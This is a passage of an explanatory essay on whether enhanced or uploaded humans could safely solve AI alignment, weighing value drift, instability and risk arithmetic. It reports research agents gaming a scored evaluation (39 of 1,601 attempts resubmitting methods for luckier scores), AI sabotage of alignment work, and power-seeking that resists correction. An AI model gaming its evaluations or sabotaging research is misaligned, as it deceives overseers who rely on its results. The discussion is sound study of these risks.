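# Whether people who enhance their own minds could safely help solve AI alignment

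## What is the proposal, and what would "safe enough" mean?

AI alignment is the problem of making a very capable AI pursue ends that are good for people. In the 2000s it was usually called "friendly AI", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a study of how to design an AI that would act benevolently. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, and has argued at different times against enhancing people first and in favour of it. The problem is most pressing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, because people might be unable to correct such a system if it were running with the wrong aims. There is no proposed solution that researchers generally accept.

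One response is to make the researchers smarter. Human intelligence amplification is any method of making living or future people substantially better at solving hard problems, such as drugs, surgery or embryo selection. The most ambitious version uses whole brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain and running a model of it that behaves as that person would. A person running as such an emulation is called an upload. Nobody has been uploaded yet, but Anna Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* describes a copy so exact that it has the original's behaviour, goals and voice.

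Uploading alone wouldn't make anyone more intelligent. A fast computer could run the upload at many times human speed, but improving the mind itself requires changes to the model. This is called self-modification when the upload chooses and makes the changes, and recursive self-improvement when each gain in ability helps to design the next change. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea of recursive self-improvement to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to make itself smarter would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. People already improve themselves by study and practice, but nobody has rewritten their own brain.

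Suppose that a mathematician, Ines, has worked on alignment for ten years and is stuck. A laboratory scans her brain and creates an upload, which remembers the problem and is stuck at the same place. The laboratory runs the upload at a hundred times human speed, but she still cannot find the answer. So she saves a copy of herself and alters the working version to hold more steps of a proof in mind at once. The change seems to go well. With her better memory, she gets through the neuroscience literature and finds a second change, then a third that she could not have understood before the first. After forty changes, she announces that she has solved alignment. Her old colleagues cannot follow the proof, so they must decide whether to build an AI based on it when only the altered Ines can vouch for it.

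### From Vinge to the revival of 2025

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described "intelligence amplification" as a route to superhuman minds alongside AI. He had something milder in mind than Ines: better interfaces, networks, teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and perhaps direct links to the brain. He thought this route much easier than pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He had also hoped to find it clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself suspected that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with millions of years of deadly competition behind it. He also asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown vast could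 have with the person it used to be, an early form of the worry about changing values.

Yudkowsky was interested in enhancement before he warned against it. In December 2002, he wrote that he would like to see research organizations pursue it, and he offered his own ideas to anyone who would provide at least $100 million a year and find a way past the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. He had neither the money nor a legal route, and he worked on AI. A reader later quoted the passage in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008).

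He gave his reasons for that order in a book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In the section *AI versus human intelligence enhancement*, he imagined someone who would like to see individual people scanned neuron by neuron before anyone develops AI, and then "upgraded, slowly but surely, until they are super-smart". He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid growing attached to an option that did not exist. He noted that faithfully simulating a brain takes far more computing power than the brain contains. He compared enhancement to inflating a bird and AI to building a 747, and warned that if AI is easier, waiting for enhancement could be fatal. He also saw safety problems with enhancement, serious enough to raise the question of whether friendly AI should come first. He was open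 to changing his mind, and wrote that he might "switch jobs" if somebody found a technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

In January 2009, Yudkowsky gave a sharper warning. He argued that evolution had fitted each part of the brain to the other parts as they are, so a series of upgrades would probably break something. He granted that trial and error might work for upgrading humans, though he thought it could not work for AI. But he expected people who tried it without help to face a race against madness, and he thought their goals might also shift too gradually for them to notice. He preferred to build a carefully designed AI first, then let it find a safe way to upgrade human minds.

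Others in the same circle drew the opposite conclusion. Wei Dai's 2011 post *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* argued that building a friendly AI probably takes more intelligence than building a dangerous one. Dai therefore favoured delaying AI while embryo selection or cloning produced more geniuses, or developing emulation first and enhancing the emulated minds in software. Salamon, reporting joint work with Carl Shulman, gave different reasons for favouring emulation. She argued that uploads are relatively well understood and could turn a short lead into a long one. If a project were four years ahead of its rivals and its uploads ran a thousand times faster than people, it would have four thousand years of thinking time for safety. Nearly all of that benefit comes from speed, copying and careful testing. Her talk treated editing as an extra, and she warned that edited brains "can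 become inhuman fast". According to one participant, most people at a workshop after one of the Singularity Summits of that period, including Yudkowsky, hoped that uploads would arrive before AGI.

By 2023 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that nobody would solve alignment within a few years and that he hoped human enhancement would work, though he doubted that genetically engineered people would be ready in time. His list of possible methods that year included modifying uploads. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, call for a halt to the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The book's online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, presents enhancement as the most promising of several things to try after the halt. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to make people smarter, says in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025)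 that he supports enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does.

### What changed between the warning and the endorsement

The biggest change in the proposal is the size of the enhancement. In 2009 Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to be a hundred times as smart. The supplement to the 2025 book proposes researchers "one or two steps beyond" Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. They would need to be just capable enough to design an aligned, stable AI, and would then leave it to that AI to become superintelligent. The supplement explicitly states that the researchers would not need to keep their own minds intact while growing into vast superintelligences.

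He had also become more pessimistic about the alternative, building AI. The AI he preferred in 2009 was modular and cleanly designed, and could upgrade itself with guarantees of correctness. In 2025 he and Soares describe companies growing AI systems that nobody understands, and they judge that humans are "nowhere close" to solving alignment. This makes enhancing human minds, though risky, look better by comparison, even if nothing about the brain has changed.

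The third difference is time. The enhancers of 2009 worked under time pressure, while the supplement gives a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades inside a well-designed institution, with AI development stopped. It also calls for choosing people who start out visibly altruistic and raising their intelligence slowly.

None of this retracts the argument about the brain's fragility. The supplement comes closest to answering it by saying that augmented people would keep "essentially the same brain architecture, emotions, etc." This is plausible for small changes, but it is an expectation stated without evidence. The endorsement also doesn't cover Ines. It is based on biotechnology and a modest gain that then stops, whereas she keeps changing herself, and each change depends on the judgement of a mind that the earlier changes produced. The 2023 list includes modified uploads as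 an option again, so we can't say Yudkowsky rules them out, but the reasons he gave for confidence in 2025 apply to people who stay close to the human range.

### Three dangers

The enhanced person may become psychologically unstable, losing sound perception, reasoning or emotional control, as in psychosis or mania. A severe breakdown is easy to see. If colleagues catch it early, they lose a researcher and may have terribly harmed a volunteer, but the rest of the world is no worse off. A breakdown is more dangerous to others if it takes time to become apparent or if the person already has great power.

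The person may instead stay lucid and come to want different things. Value drift is a change in what a mind ultimately cares about that its earlier self would reject on reflection. A researcher who learns more and revises an opinion for reasons her earlier self would accept has not drifted. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* describes how drift could happen in an AI. The system first improves itself haphazardly, making changes that are gains on balance but may shift its values. Later it becomes skilled enough to modify itself reliably, and it locks in whatever values it then has. The same could happen to an upload, who would learn how to protect her values only after they had changed. Drift is also harder to detect than madness, because a capable person whose aims have changed can still do excellent work.

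Even if every enhanced person is sane and decent, the research could also do harm by speeding up dangerous AI. Salamon listed three inputs to whole brain emulation (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) and observed that all three would also speed up brain-like AI, which is built from principles learned from the brain without copying any particular person. A laboratory that set out to scan Ines might publish what another laboratory needed to build such an AI. Smarter people could also work on AI directly. One reader of Dai's post objected that getting them to reduce the risk from AI is an alignment problem of its own, since they might speed up AI instead or ignore the risk.

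Abuse of power can fall under more than one of these categories. An enhanced group might seize control because its members' values had drifted, or because they were ambitious from the start and enhancement gave them the means. The supplement concedes that this worry is "entirely reasonable" and proposes careful selection, slow enhancement and good institutions as remedies.

### How much danger would be acceptable?

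No enhancement programme could be free of risk, and neither is doing without one. A test of "safe enough" therefore has to compare two gambles. Let *a* be the chance that people solve alignment without enhancement. Let *g* be the gain, the amount by which enhancement would raise that chance if it caused no disaster. Let *h* be the chance that enhancement causes a catastrophe of its own, one that ends any hope of a good outcome. Without the plan, the chance of success is *a*. With it, the world must first escape the new catastrophe and then solve alignment at the improved odds, so the chance is (*a* + *g*)(1 − *h*). The plan helps if

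(*a* + *g*)(1 − *h*) > *a*,

which rearranges to

*h* < *g* / (*a* + *g*).

Two cases show how the limit on *h* changes, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. If *a* and *g* are both 0.2, enhancement would double the chance of success, and the plan is worth trying for any *h* below 0.5. If *a* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.11. Someone who expects ordinary research to succeed should therefore accept far less danger from enhancement than someone who expects it to fail, so the two could disagree about the plan even if they agreed on every fact about the brain.

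Pessimism about ordinary research does not by itself justify tolerating a high *h*, however, because the limit depends on how large the gain is relative to the chance people already have. If *a* stays at 0.2 but *g* falls to 0.02, the limit drops to about 0.09. A sceptical reader of Dai's post asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability would at least double the probability of a friendly AI. This amounts to asking whether *g* is at least as large as *a*, which is the condition for tolerating an *h* of one half.

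The test scores every failure as zero, but the tolerable risk depends heavily on what sort of disaster one expects. Some might be worse than extinction. Vinge thought that physical extinction "may not be the scariest possibility", and in 2009 Yudkowsky feared that a botched upgrade could produce insane rulers with godlike power, whereas a malfunctioning AI would mostly just kill people. If success is worth 1, ordinary failure 0, and a catastrophe from enhancement −*L*, the condition becomes *h* < *g* / (*a* + *g* + *L*). With *a* and *g* both at 0.2, the tolerable risk falls from 0.5 to about 0.14 if a catastrophe is as bad as success is good (*L* = 1), and to about 0.02 if it is ten times as bad (*L* = 10). Dai leaned the other way, suggesting that a disaster that began with enhanced humans would be more likely to leave a future shaped in part by human values. If such a future kept a tenth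 of the value of success (*L* = −0.1), the tolerable risk would rise to about 0.67.

It also holds *a* fixed, but the programme could lower *a* by drawing money and talent away from ordinary alignment research, or by advancing brain science that brings dangerous AI sooner and leaves everyone less time. If the programme lowers *a* from 0.8 to 0.75 in the second case, while *g* stays at 0.1, the limit on *h* falls from 0.11 to about 0.06. A drop of 0.1 in *a* would cancel the gain completely.

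The sum leaves out the suffering of volunteers and the question of who may accept such a risk on everyone's behalf. It includes timing only through *g*, but timing may decide the result. According to the supplement, enhancement cannot run alongside an AI race, because even researchers well past Einstein's level would probably not solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence fast enough to win. On that view, *g* is close to zero unless AI development stops first, and when *g* is zero, no positive value of *h* passes the test.

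## Why might smarter people solve alignment when present researchers have not?

Enhancement can raise the chance of success only if a shortage of intelligence is holding alignment research back. The main constraint might instead be money, time or political will. Supporters of enhancement believe that present researchers cannot tell a working solution from a failed one, and that they will get few chances to find out by experiment. They expect people somewhat smarter than today's best researchers to do better and to keep ordinary human motives. Even if they are right, AI systems might do the same work sooner.

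### Telling a solution from a mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard alignment as fundamentally unsolvable, but they argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that a researcher's belief that she has solved it is currently poor evidence that she has. They compare the situation to alchemy. Believing that you are about to turn lead into gold is different from understanding the nuclear physics that would really do it. In principle a person should be able to tell the difference, but the alchemists reliably failed to. Modern scientists also hold on to favourite theories until experiments leave them no choice, and some never let go. This usually does little damage, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that with superintelligence, one such error could kill everyone.

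Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in a hundred serious proposals for aligning a superintelligence would work, and that researchers endorse 90% of the working proposals and 30% of the failures. Out of 10,000 proposals, they would endorse 90 good ones and 2,970 bad ones, so an endorsed proposal would have about a 3% chance of working. If smarter researchers endorsed only 1% of the failures, they would endorse 90 good proposals and 99 bad ones, and the chance would rise to 48%. If they instead had ten times as many good ideas among the 10,000 but judged them no better than before, they would endorse 900 good proposals and 2,700 bad ones, and the chance would be 25%. With these numbers, getting better at rejecting wrong ideas raises the chance that an endorsed proposal works more than having ten times as many right ones does.

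Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater intelligence to improve that kind of judgement. They think people a step or two beyond Einstein would catch themselves rationalising and correct for their own flaws in dozens of ways. In their view, such people would still make plenty of mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar subjects. The main evidence is Einstein, who arrived at general relativity from a few faint empirical hints, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious.

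This is one success, chosen in hindsight. Einstein also spent about the last thirty years of his life on a unified field theory that never worked, and Isaac Newton wrote at great length about alchemy. Both men were about as able as scientists get, and both went wrong for years on subjects where experiments gave them little correction. Alignment may be another such subject. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people beyond Einstein's level, but nobody has observed such people, so it is a guess that their confidence would track the truth.

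### Problems that allow few attempts

Benson-Tilsen starts his argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* with the claim that helping takes much more understanding than harming. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to draw steady power from it. He thinks it is likewise easier to build an AI that causes havoc than one that benefits people. Dai made a similar argument in 2011.

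He then adds a point about the number of attempts. People trying to build AGI can fail, study the failure and try again, since an AI that doesn't work leaves everybody alive. People trying to align AGI may get only one attempt, because a mistake could be fatal. They cannot rely on trial and error to do their thinking for them, and they need theory and foresight instead. He concludes that a greater capacity for difficult new ideas should help good projects more than bad ones. (Whether enhancement would speed up dangerous AI even more is a separate question.)

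The case for smarter researchers depends largely on how far lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones. If most failures show up early and in mild forms, researchers can learn from them, and alignment needs many competent people with enough time. If the worst failures appear only in systems that people can no longer correct, researchers have to foresee them. Benson-Tilsen assumes something close to the second case. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he writes that most of the important problems show up mainly in real AGIs, so current experiments give little relevant information.

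Benson-Tilsen also offers a shorter argument based on the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised in 2006 to expose bias towards the status quo. Under this test, anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad must explain why the present amount happens to be the best one. Benson-Tilsen applies the test to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He denies that making many people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and he finds it implausible that today's level of intelligence is exactly right. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk, though he says this isn't really a proof.

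A critic who thinks technical skill is the source of the danger could reject the first step and answer that lower intelligence would be safer, because a less able humanity might take longer to build AGI. The test also lets people defend the status quo if they have a reason for it. Benson-Tilsen gives one in the sequel: institutions that restrain dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could disrupt them. Even if the test succeeds, it shows only that more intelligence would probably help, and it cannot distinguish a gain of 0.2 from one of 0.002.

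### Does ability keep mattering at the top?

If extra ability stopped improving research above some threshold, making brilliant people smarter would not help. The best-known evidence on this comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its researchers gave the SAT, an American college entrance test, to children of about twelve, because ordinary school tests were too easy to show differences within the top one per cent. They then followed the children into middle age.

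Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) looked at 1,586 participants from the top one per cent, more than 25 years after the test. Among people with the same highest degree, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, and this held even for people with doctorates. This counts against a threshold anywhere near the top one per cent above which more ability stops helping. Matthew Makel and colleagues (2016) traced 259 people from a similar programme at Duke University who had scored at about the level of the top one in 10,000. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 7.5% had academic tenure and 9% held patents.

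These rates are high, but more than nine in ten of the Duke group held no patent. Exceptional ability seems to make achievement more likely, but not typical. The studies are also observational. High-scoring children may have had better schooling, more encouragement or a stronger interest in science, none of which would come from a treatment that raised ability alone. Patents and papers are also a weak measure of the ability to solve a problem that a whole field has failed to solve. The data stop at the top of the present human range, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want people beyond it.

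One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that there is probably room for improvement above that range. *Homo sapiens* is only about a quarter of a million years old and is presumably not far past the minimum intelligence needed for technology, so a rise of 20 or 30 IQ points might make a significant difference on problems like alignment. This is plausible, since the first species able to build a technological society need not be especially good at running one. But it doesn't show how much more intelligence alignment would take.

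Enhancement could also produce many more people at the level of today's best. If ability in a group follows a normal distribution, a modest rise in the average greatly increases the number of people far above the old average. The table shows the effect of raising the average by one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points.

| Level, in standard deviations above the old mean | Share before | Share after | Increase |
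|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.135% | 2.28% | 17 times |
| +4 | 0.003% | 0.135% | 43 times |
| +5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 times |

If everyone in a group of a million gained 15 IQ points, the number of people more than four standard deviations above the original average would rise from about 32 to about 1,350. If solving alignment takes a rare kind of mind, this is a much bigger change than a 15-point gain sounds.

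The multiplier depends heavily on the size of the rise and on who gets it. A gain of 5 points would roughly quadruple the number above +4. If only 1% of the population received the full 15 points, the number above +4 in the whole population would rise by about 42%, because everyone else's scores would stay the same. The calculation also depends on the normal curve holding four standard deviations out, where there are too few people to check it well. And it uses test scores, which are useful only as far as they reflect the ability needed to solve alignment.

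### Intelligence without judgement

Another commenter under the sequel used the same arithmetic to argue against enhancement. About 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (three standard deviations above average). The commenter said that almost none of them are trying to do anything about existential risk from AI, and named the mathematician Terence Tao as one who isn't. Ten years ago they might not have thought about AI, but the commenter held that this no longer excuses them. The commenter inferred that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little to fix humanity's main weakness, and might create strategic problems that are even harder to handle.

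A reply disputed the figure of 11 million, which assumes that the whole world has the average IQ of the rich countries where psychologists calibrate the tests. The commenter had obtained the figure from an AI model, which lowered it to 1 million when the global average was set at 90. A further attempt using regional figures gave 7.5 million. None of these numbers is reliable, because estimates of extremes can be very sensitive to the assumed average. Here, a 10-point change reduced the result by a factor of eleven. The objection still holds, though, because even a million people is a very large pool to supply so few.

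The comment is weaker evidence about judgement. A mathematician may stay out of AI safety because she loves her own subject, doubts that the risk is large or sees nothing useful she could do, and only some of these would be strategic errors. But it does show that high intelligence doesn't by itself bring people to the problem. An enhancement programme couldn't count on producing alignment researchers unless it also selected, persuaded or paid people to do the work.

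Much of the dispute depends on what strategic competence would look like after substantial enhancement. Benson-Tilsen tentatively compares it to solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people and organising large groups. He thinks each of these takes high cognitive ability together with other traits that nobody has properly identified. More intelligence still helps people who have those traits a great deal. It can partly compensate people who lack them, but only if they have good ideas to learn from, and it takes a large gain in intelligence to make up a small part of the difference.

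If he is right, poor judgement limits the gain from enhancement but doesn't remove it. Suppose that a breakthrough needs both ability more than four standard deviations above today's average and a kind of judgement that one person in a hundred has, and that the two are unrelated. In a group of a million, the expected number of people with both is about 0.3. If enhancement raised average ability by one standard deviation, that number would rise to 13 or 14, about 43 times as many, even if nobody's judgement improved. The result would be different if hardly anybody had the necessary judgement, or if enhancement made it rarer.

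The sequel raises a harsher version of the worry, that people who become more capable without becoming wiser could be more dangerous than before. Similarly, a three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength might do little damage with an adult's self-control, but would be a disaster without it. In the first essay, Benson-Tilsen answered that wisdom and judgement are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, so greater brainpower should improve them too. This may be partly true, but it overlooks a problem he accepts in the sequel, that traits which are hard to measure are hard to increase. There are good tests of IQ but, as one commenter complained, no equivalent test of wisdom. A real programme would probably aim to raise IQ, in the hope that the rest followed.

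Alignment may suffer more from this imbalance than other subjects. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, alignment research calls for patience, humility about one's own ideas, the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail, and the ability to stay sane while thinking about strange and frightening things. Benson-Tilsen expects shortages of these traits to reduce what alignment gains from higher IQ. Humility and the habit of looking for failures would also stop a researcher from endorsing the bad proposals in the earlier example, where much of the benefit came from better judgement. Benson-Tilsen infers that alignment gains most from a few extremely able people, and has no special advantage from a larger number who are only somewhat smarter.

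### Starting with human motives

A machine that could solve alignment might lack the motivation to do so, or might pursue the wrong version of it. Enhanced people at least begin with human concerns. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists "augmentation" as one way to obtain a superintelligence with good motives. It starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent, which avoids having to specify good motives from scratch. The method depends on how good the initial motives are and whether they survive the process, and their survival can't be taken for granted after many rounds of change.

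The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar "enhanced human labor" path in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If neither ordinary people nor AI systems as capable as top human experts can solve the problem, techniques such as whole brain emulation might supply better-than-human researchers who have human-like values by default. Carlsmith supports ethical and cautious work in this direction, but he worries that this path would require too much restraint from AI developers if AI progressed quickly.

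Carlsmith is also more doubtful than Yudkowsky and Soares about how much safety human motives guarantee. In an earlier essay, he points out that the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power (power helps with almost any goal) applies to human-like goals as well. People feel fairly safe around each other mainly because society limits what any individual can do. There is no long record of people declining to take over when they were likely to succeed. Humans are also not especially willing to let others correct them or shut them down, while developers put a lot of effort into shaping an AI's goals. Carlsmith concludes that enhanced people may not be safe if they have the same opportunities to seize control that worry us about advanced AI.

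The argument from motives is therefore stronger for the modest enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares propose than for fast uploads. Researchers a little above Einstein's level would still depend on colleagues, institutions and the law, whereas an upload running at a hundred times human speed might not.

### Having AI do the research

Most AI companies would prefer to give the work to AI. Carlsmith calls the first goal an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike for an AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. It could work much faster than people and run in many copies, advantages that biologically enhanced people would lack.

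Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to solve a problem as deep as alignment would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people have no reliable way to check its proposals. Carlsmith accepts part of the second objection but thinks it applies more to some kinds of research than others. Some research only has to improve a number. Some resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics can settle whether a result is good. The rest is conceptual work, closer to philosophy, where people can do little more than think about the answer and have a poor record of reaching agreement. He is optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments can test, and hopes this will help automate the conceptual part.

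There is now good evidence for the easiest kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, invented training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared their results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

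The agents' score rose on all ten faults. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on tests they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

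The comparison favored the agents, which could test, learn and try again, while the human ideas were never revised. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because the top score among noisy results is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat it as a direct comparison. In a separate test that is more relevant to enhancement, they gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. On problems like these, better ideas from people may add little, so smarter people might add little too.

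In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the unfinished model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This supports the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, although the audit covered only the same ten faults.

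None of this tests the hardest alignment problems. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems such as scalable oversight (supervising an AI whose work people can't easily judge) and getting a model to reveal what it knows, and they do not claim that their results carry over to such research. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes it better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Even with clear scores and a monitor, the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A lucky or misleading result would be harder to spot on a problem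 without a trusted score.

Automated alignment research could be dangerous even if the AI doesn't cheat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, distinguishes three ways it could fail. The AI might sabotage the work, or people and AI together might find no solution and know it. The paper concentrates on the third, in which the research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, and developers go ahead with false confidence.

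Enhanced researchers would face this danger too. Good human motives make sabotage less likely, but Ines could be completely honest about her proof and still have made a mistake in it. If her work is far beyond her colleagues, they may be no more able to check it than an AI's. The case for enhancement then depends on its least tested claim, that smarter people would know when they were wrong. AIs that do research have one practical advantage, because people can run them thousands of times on problems with known answers and measure how often they are mistaken.

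Progress in automated research also changes how much risk from enhancement is acceptable. Suppose that AI systems raise the chance of solving alignment without enhancement from 0.2 to 0.4 and, by doing some of the work that enhanced people would have done, reduce the gain from enhancement from 0.2 to 0.1. The highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe from enhancement then falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If AI succeeds only on problems with clear scores, and solving alignment depends on the conceptual ones, this limit hardly changes. The two approaches can also help each other, and Carlsmith favours using AI labour to develop enhancement.

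## How could people be made smarter, and could it happen in time?

Nobody can yet make a healthy adult much more intelligent. The proposed methods range from pills to running a brain on a computer. For safety, they differ in whether a person can undo a change that goes badly, and whether she can choose the next change herself, using a mind that the last one altered. Ines, the uploaded mathematician who rewrote herself forty times, could do both. Reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genomes of future children, allows neither, because other people make the only change before the child is born. It therefore involves no self-modification, while uploading allows the most.

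The gains in the table come from *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024). The last two columns follow from how each method works.

| Method | Largest gain claimed | Can the person undo it? | Can she repeat it on herself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and brain stimulation | Small | Usually, by stopping | Yes |
| Gene editing in adults | 30 to 45 IQ points | Not with any proven method | Perhaps, over several rounds |
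| Reprogenetics | About 50 IQ points | No | No, though she could use it for her children |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Unknown | Partly, by switching the implant off | Yes, by changing the software |
| Whole brain emulation | No known limit | The upload can, from a saved copy, but scanning destroys the original brain | Yes, as often as she likes |

Benson-Tilsen's overview has its own table comparing the methods, with numerical estimates. He made the numbers up, as he says when he introduces them. When a reader asked about a range of 2 to 20 standard deviations, he replied that the range was so wide because he had no idea. His reasons for liking or doubting each method are more useful than the numbers.

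### Drugs, edited cells and implants

Drugs such as caffeine and prescription stimulants alter the chemical signals between neurons. Transcranial magnetic stimulation sends magnetic pulses through the skull to make neurons fire. People can use both today, and the effects mostly wear off. Benson-Tilsen dismisses "smart drugs" as "weaksauce" without citing trials. He argues that stimulation might remove inhibitions or jolt a brain out of an unhelpful state, but probably wouldn't improve people's best thinking, because they sometimes reach it without stimulation.

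This difference matters for alignment. If a drug gave Ines four good hours a day instead of three, she would get a third more work done, side effects aside, but she still couldn't solve a problem that was beyond her on her best day.

A more ambitious kind of drug would use the body's own signalling molecules to switch on whole genetic programmes, such as those that help children learn easily. Benson-Tilsen says he hasn't looked into this enough to know whether it makes sense. Adults may have permanently lost some of the long-range connections that such learning requires.

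Geneticists have found many variants associated with slightly higher IQ, and gene editing in adults would write as many of them as possible into as many existing brain cells as possible. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is a gain of 30 to 45 IQ points. He expects the same variants to do much more in an embryo, because by adulthood many of the relevant genes are no longer active and the best periods for learning have passed. Some of an adult's brain cells would also never receive the edits. The editing tools are difficult to get into the brain, and they damage DNA. No trial has measured the effect on anyone's intelligence, so the ceiling is a guess based on this reasoning.

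Brain-computer interfaces connect electrodes in the brain to a machine. Today's implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but they don't improve reasoning. Benson-Tilsen says the basic obstacle to going further is that programmers don't know what a computer could calculate that would help a brain to think. He is more hopeful about linking distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, because neurons can adapt to signals from other neurons. He estimates that linking parts of one brain would probably take more than a million connections to have a major effect. Present implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

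Carl Shulman, whose joint work with Salamon favoured emulation, doubts that implants could make adults much smarter. In a comment on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post that argued for implants, he pointed out that much of the variation in human ability arises as the brain develops in early life. He also thought that human thinking would be the slow part of working with an AI, and that a faster connection wouldn't speed it up. His point about early development also counts against gene editing in adults.

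### Choosing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already have several embryos tested and choose among them using a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, which is enough to estimate what ordinary embryo selection could do.

Across the population, such a score has a standard deviation of about 5.2 IQ points (√0.12 × 15). Embryos from the same couple vary less than unrelated people, by a factor of about √2, so their standard deviation is about 3.7 points. The highest-scoring of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the couple's mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above it. Choosing that embryo would therefore gain about 4 points with five embryos and 6 with ten. The real gain would probably be smaller, because scores partly reflect differences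 in circumstances between families, and a couple's embryos all share the same family circumstances.

Benson-Tilsen's figure of 50 points requires a much stronger technique. One version, iterated meiotic selection, would take cells in a laboratory through the division that normally shuffles genes to make eggs and sperm. Technicians would keep the cells with the best scores, combine them and repeat, so that many generations of selection happened before any child was born. He calculates that this could move the score by ten standard deviations. Since the score's correlation with IQ is a little over one third, the expected gain is

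10 × ⅓ ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up in the same way far beyond the genomes researchers have studied. No living person has a score anywhere near ten standard deviations above average. His goal is to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one in a trillion people would reach in the present population. Even 50 points would take children of average parents less than halfway there.

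The technique doesn't exist yet either. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right pattern of marks to develop normally. Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck is producing that pattern in a laboratory-made cell. Politics could add delay. In *New cause area* (2026), he puts public support for using such methods to raise intelligence at roughly 30%, with 70% opposed. Some commenters there regard any version as eugenics, and one objects that inventors won't control how governments use it. He answers that the choice should belong to parents and that he opposes coercion, though this doesn't determine what a future government would do.

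### Copying a brain

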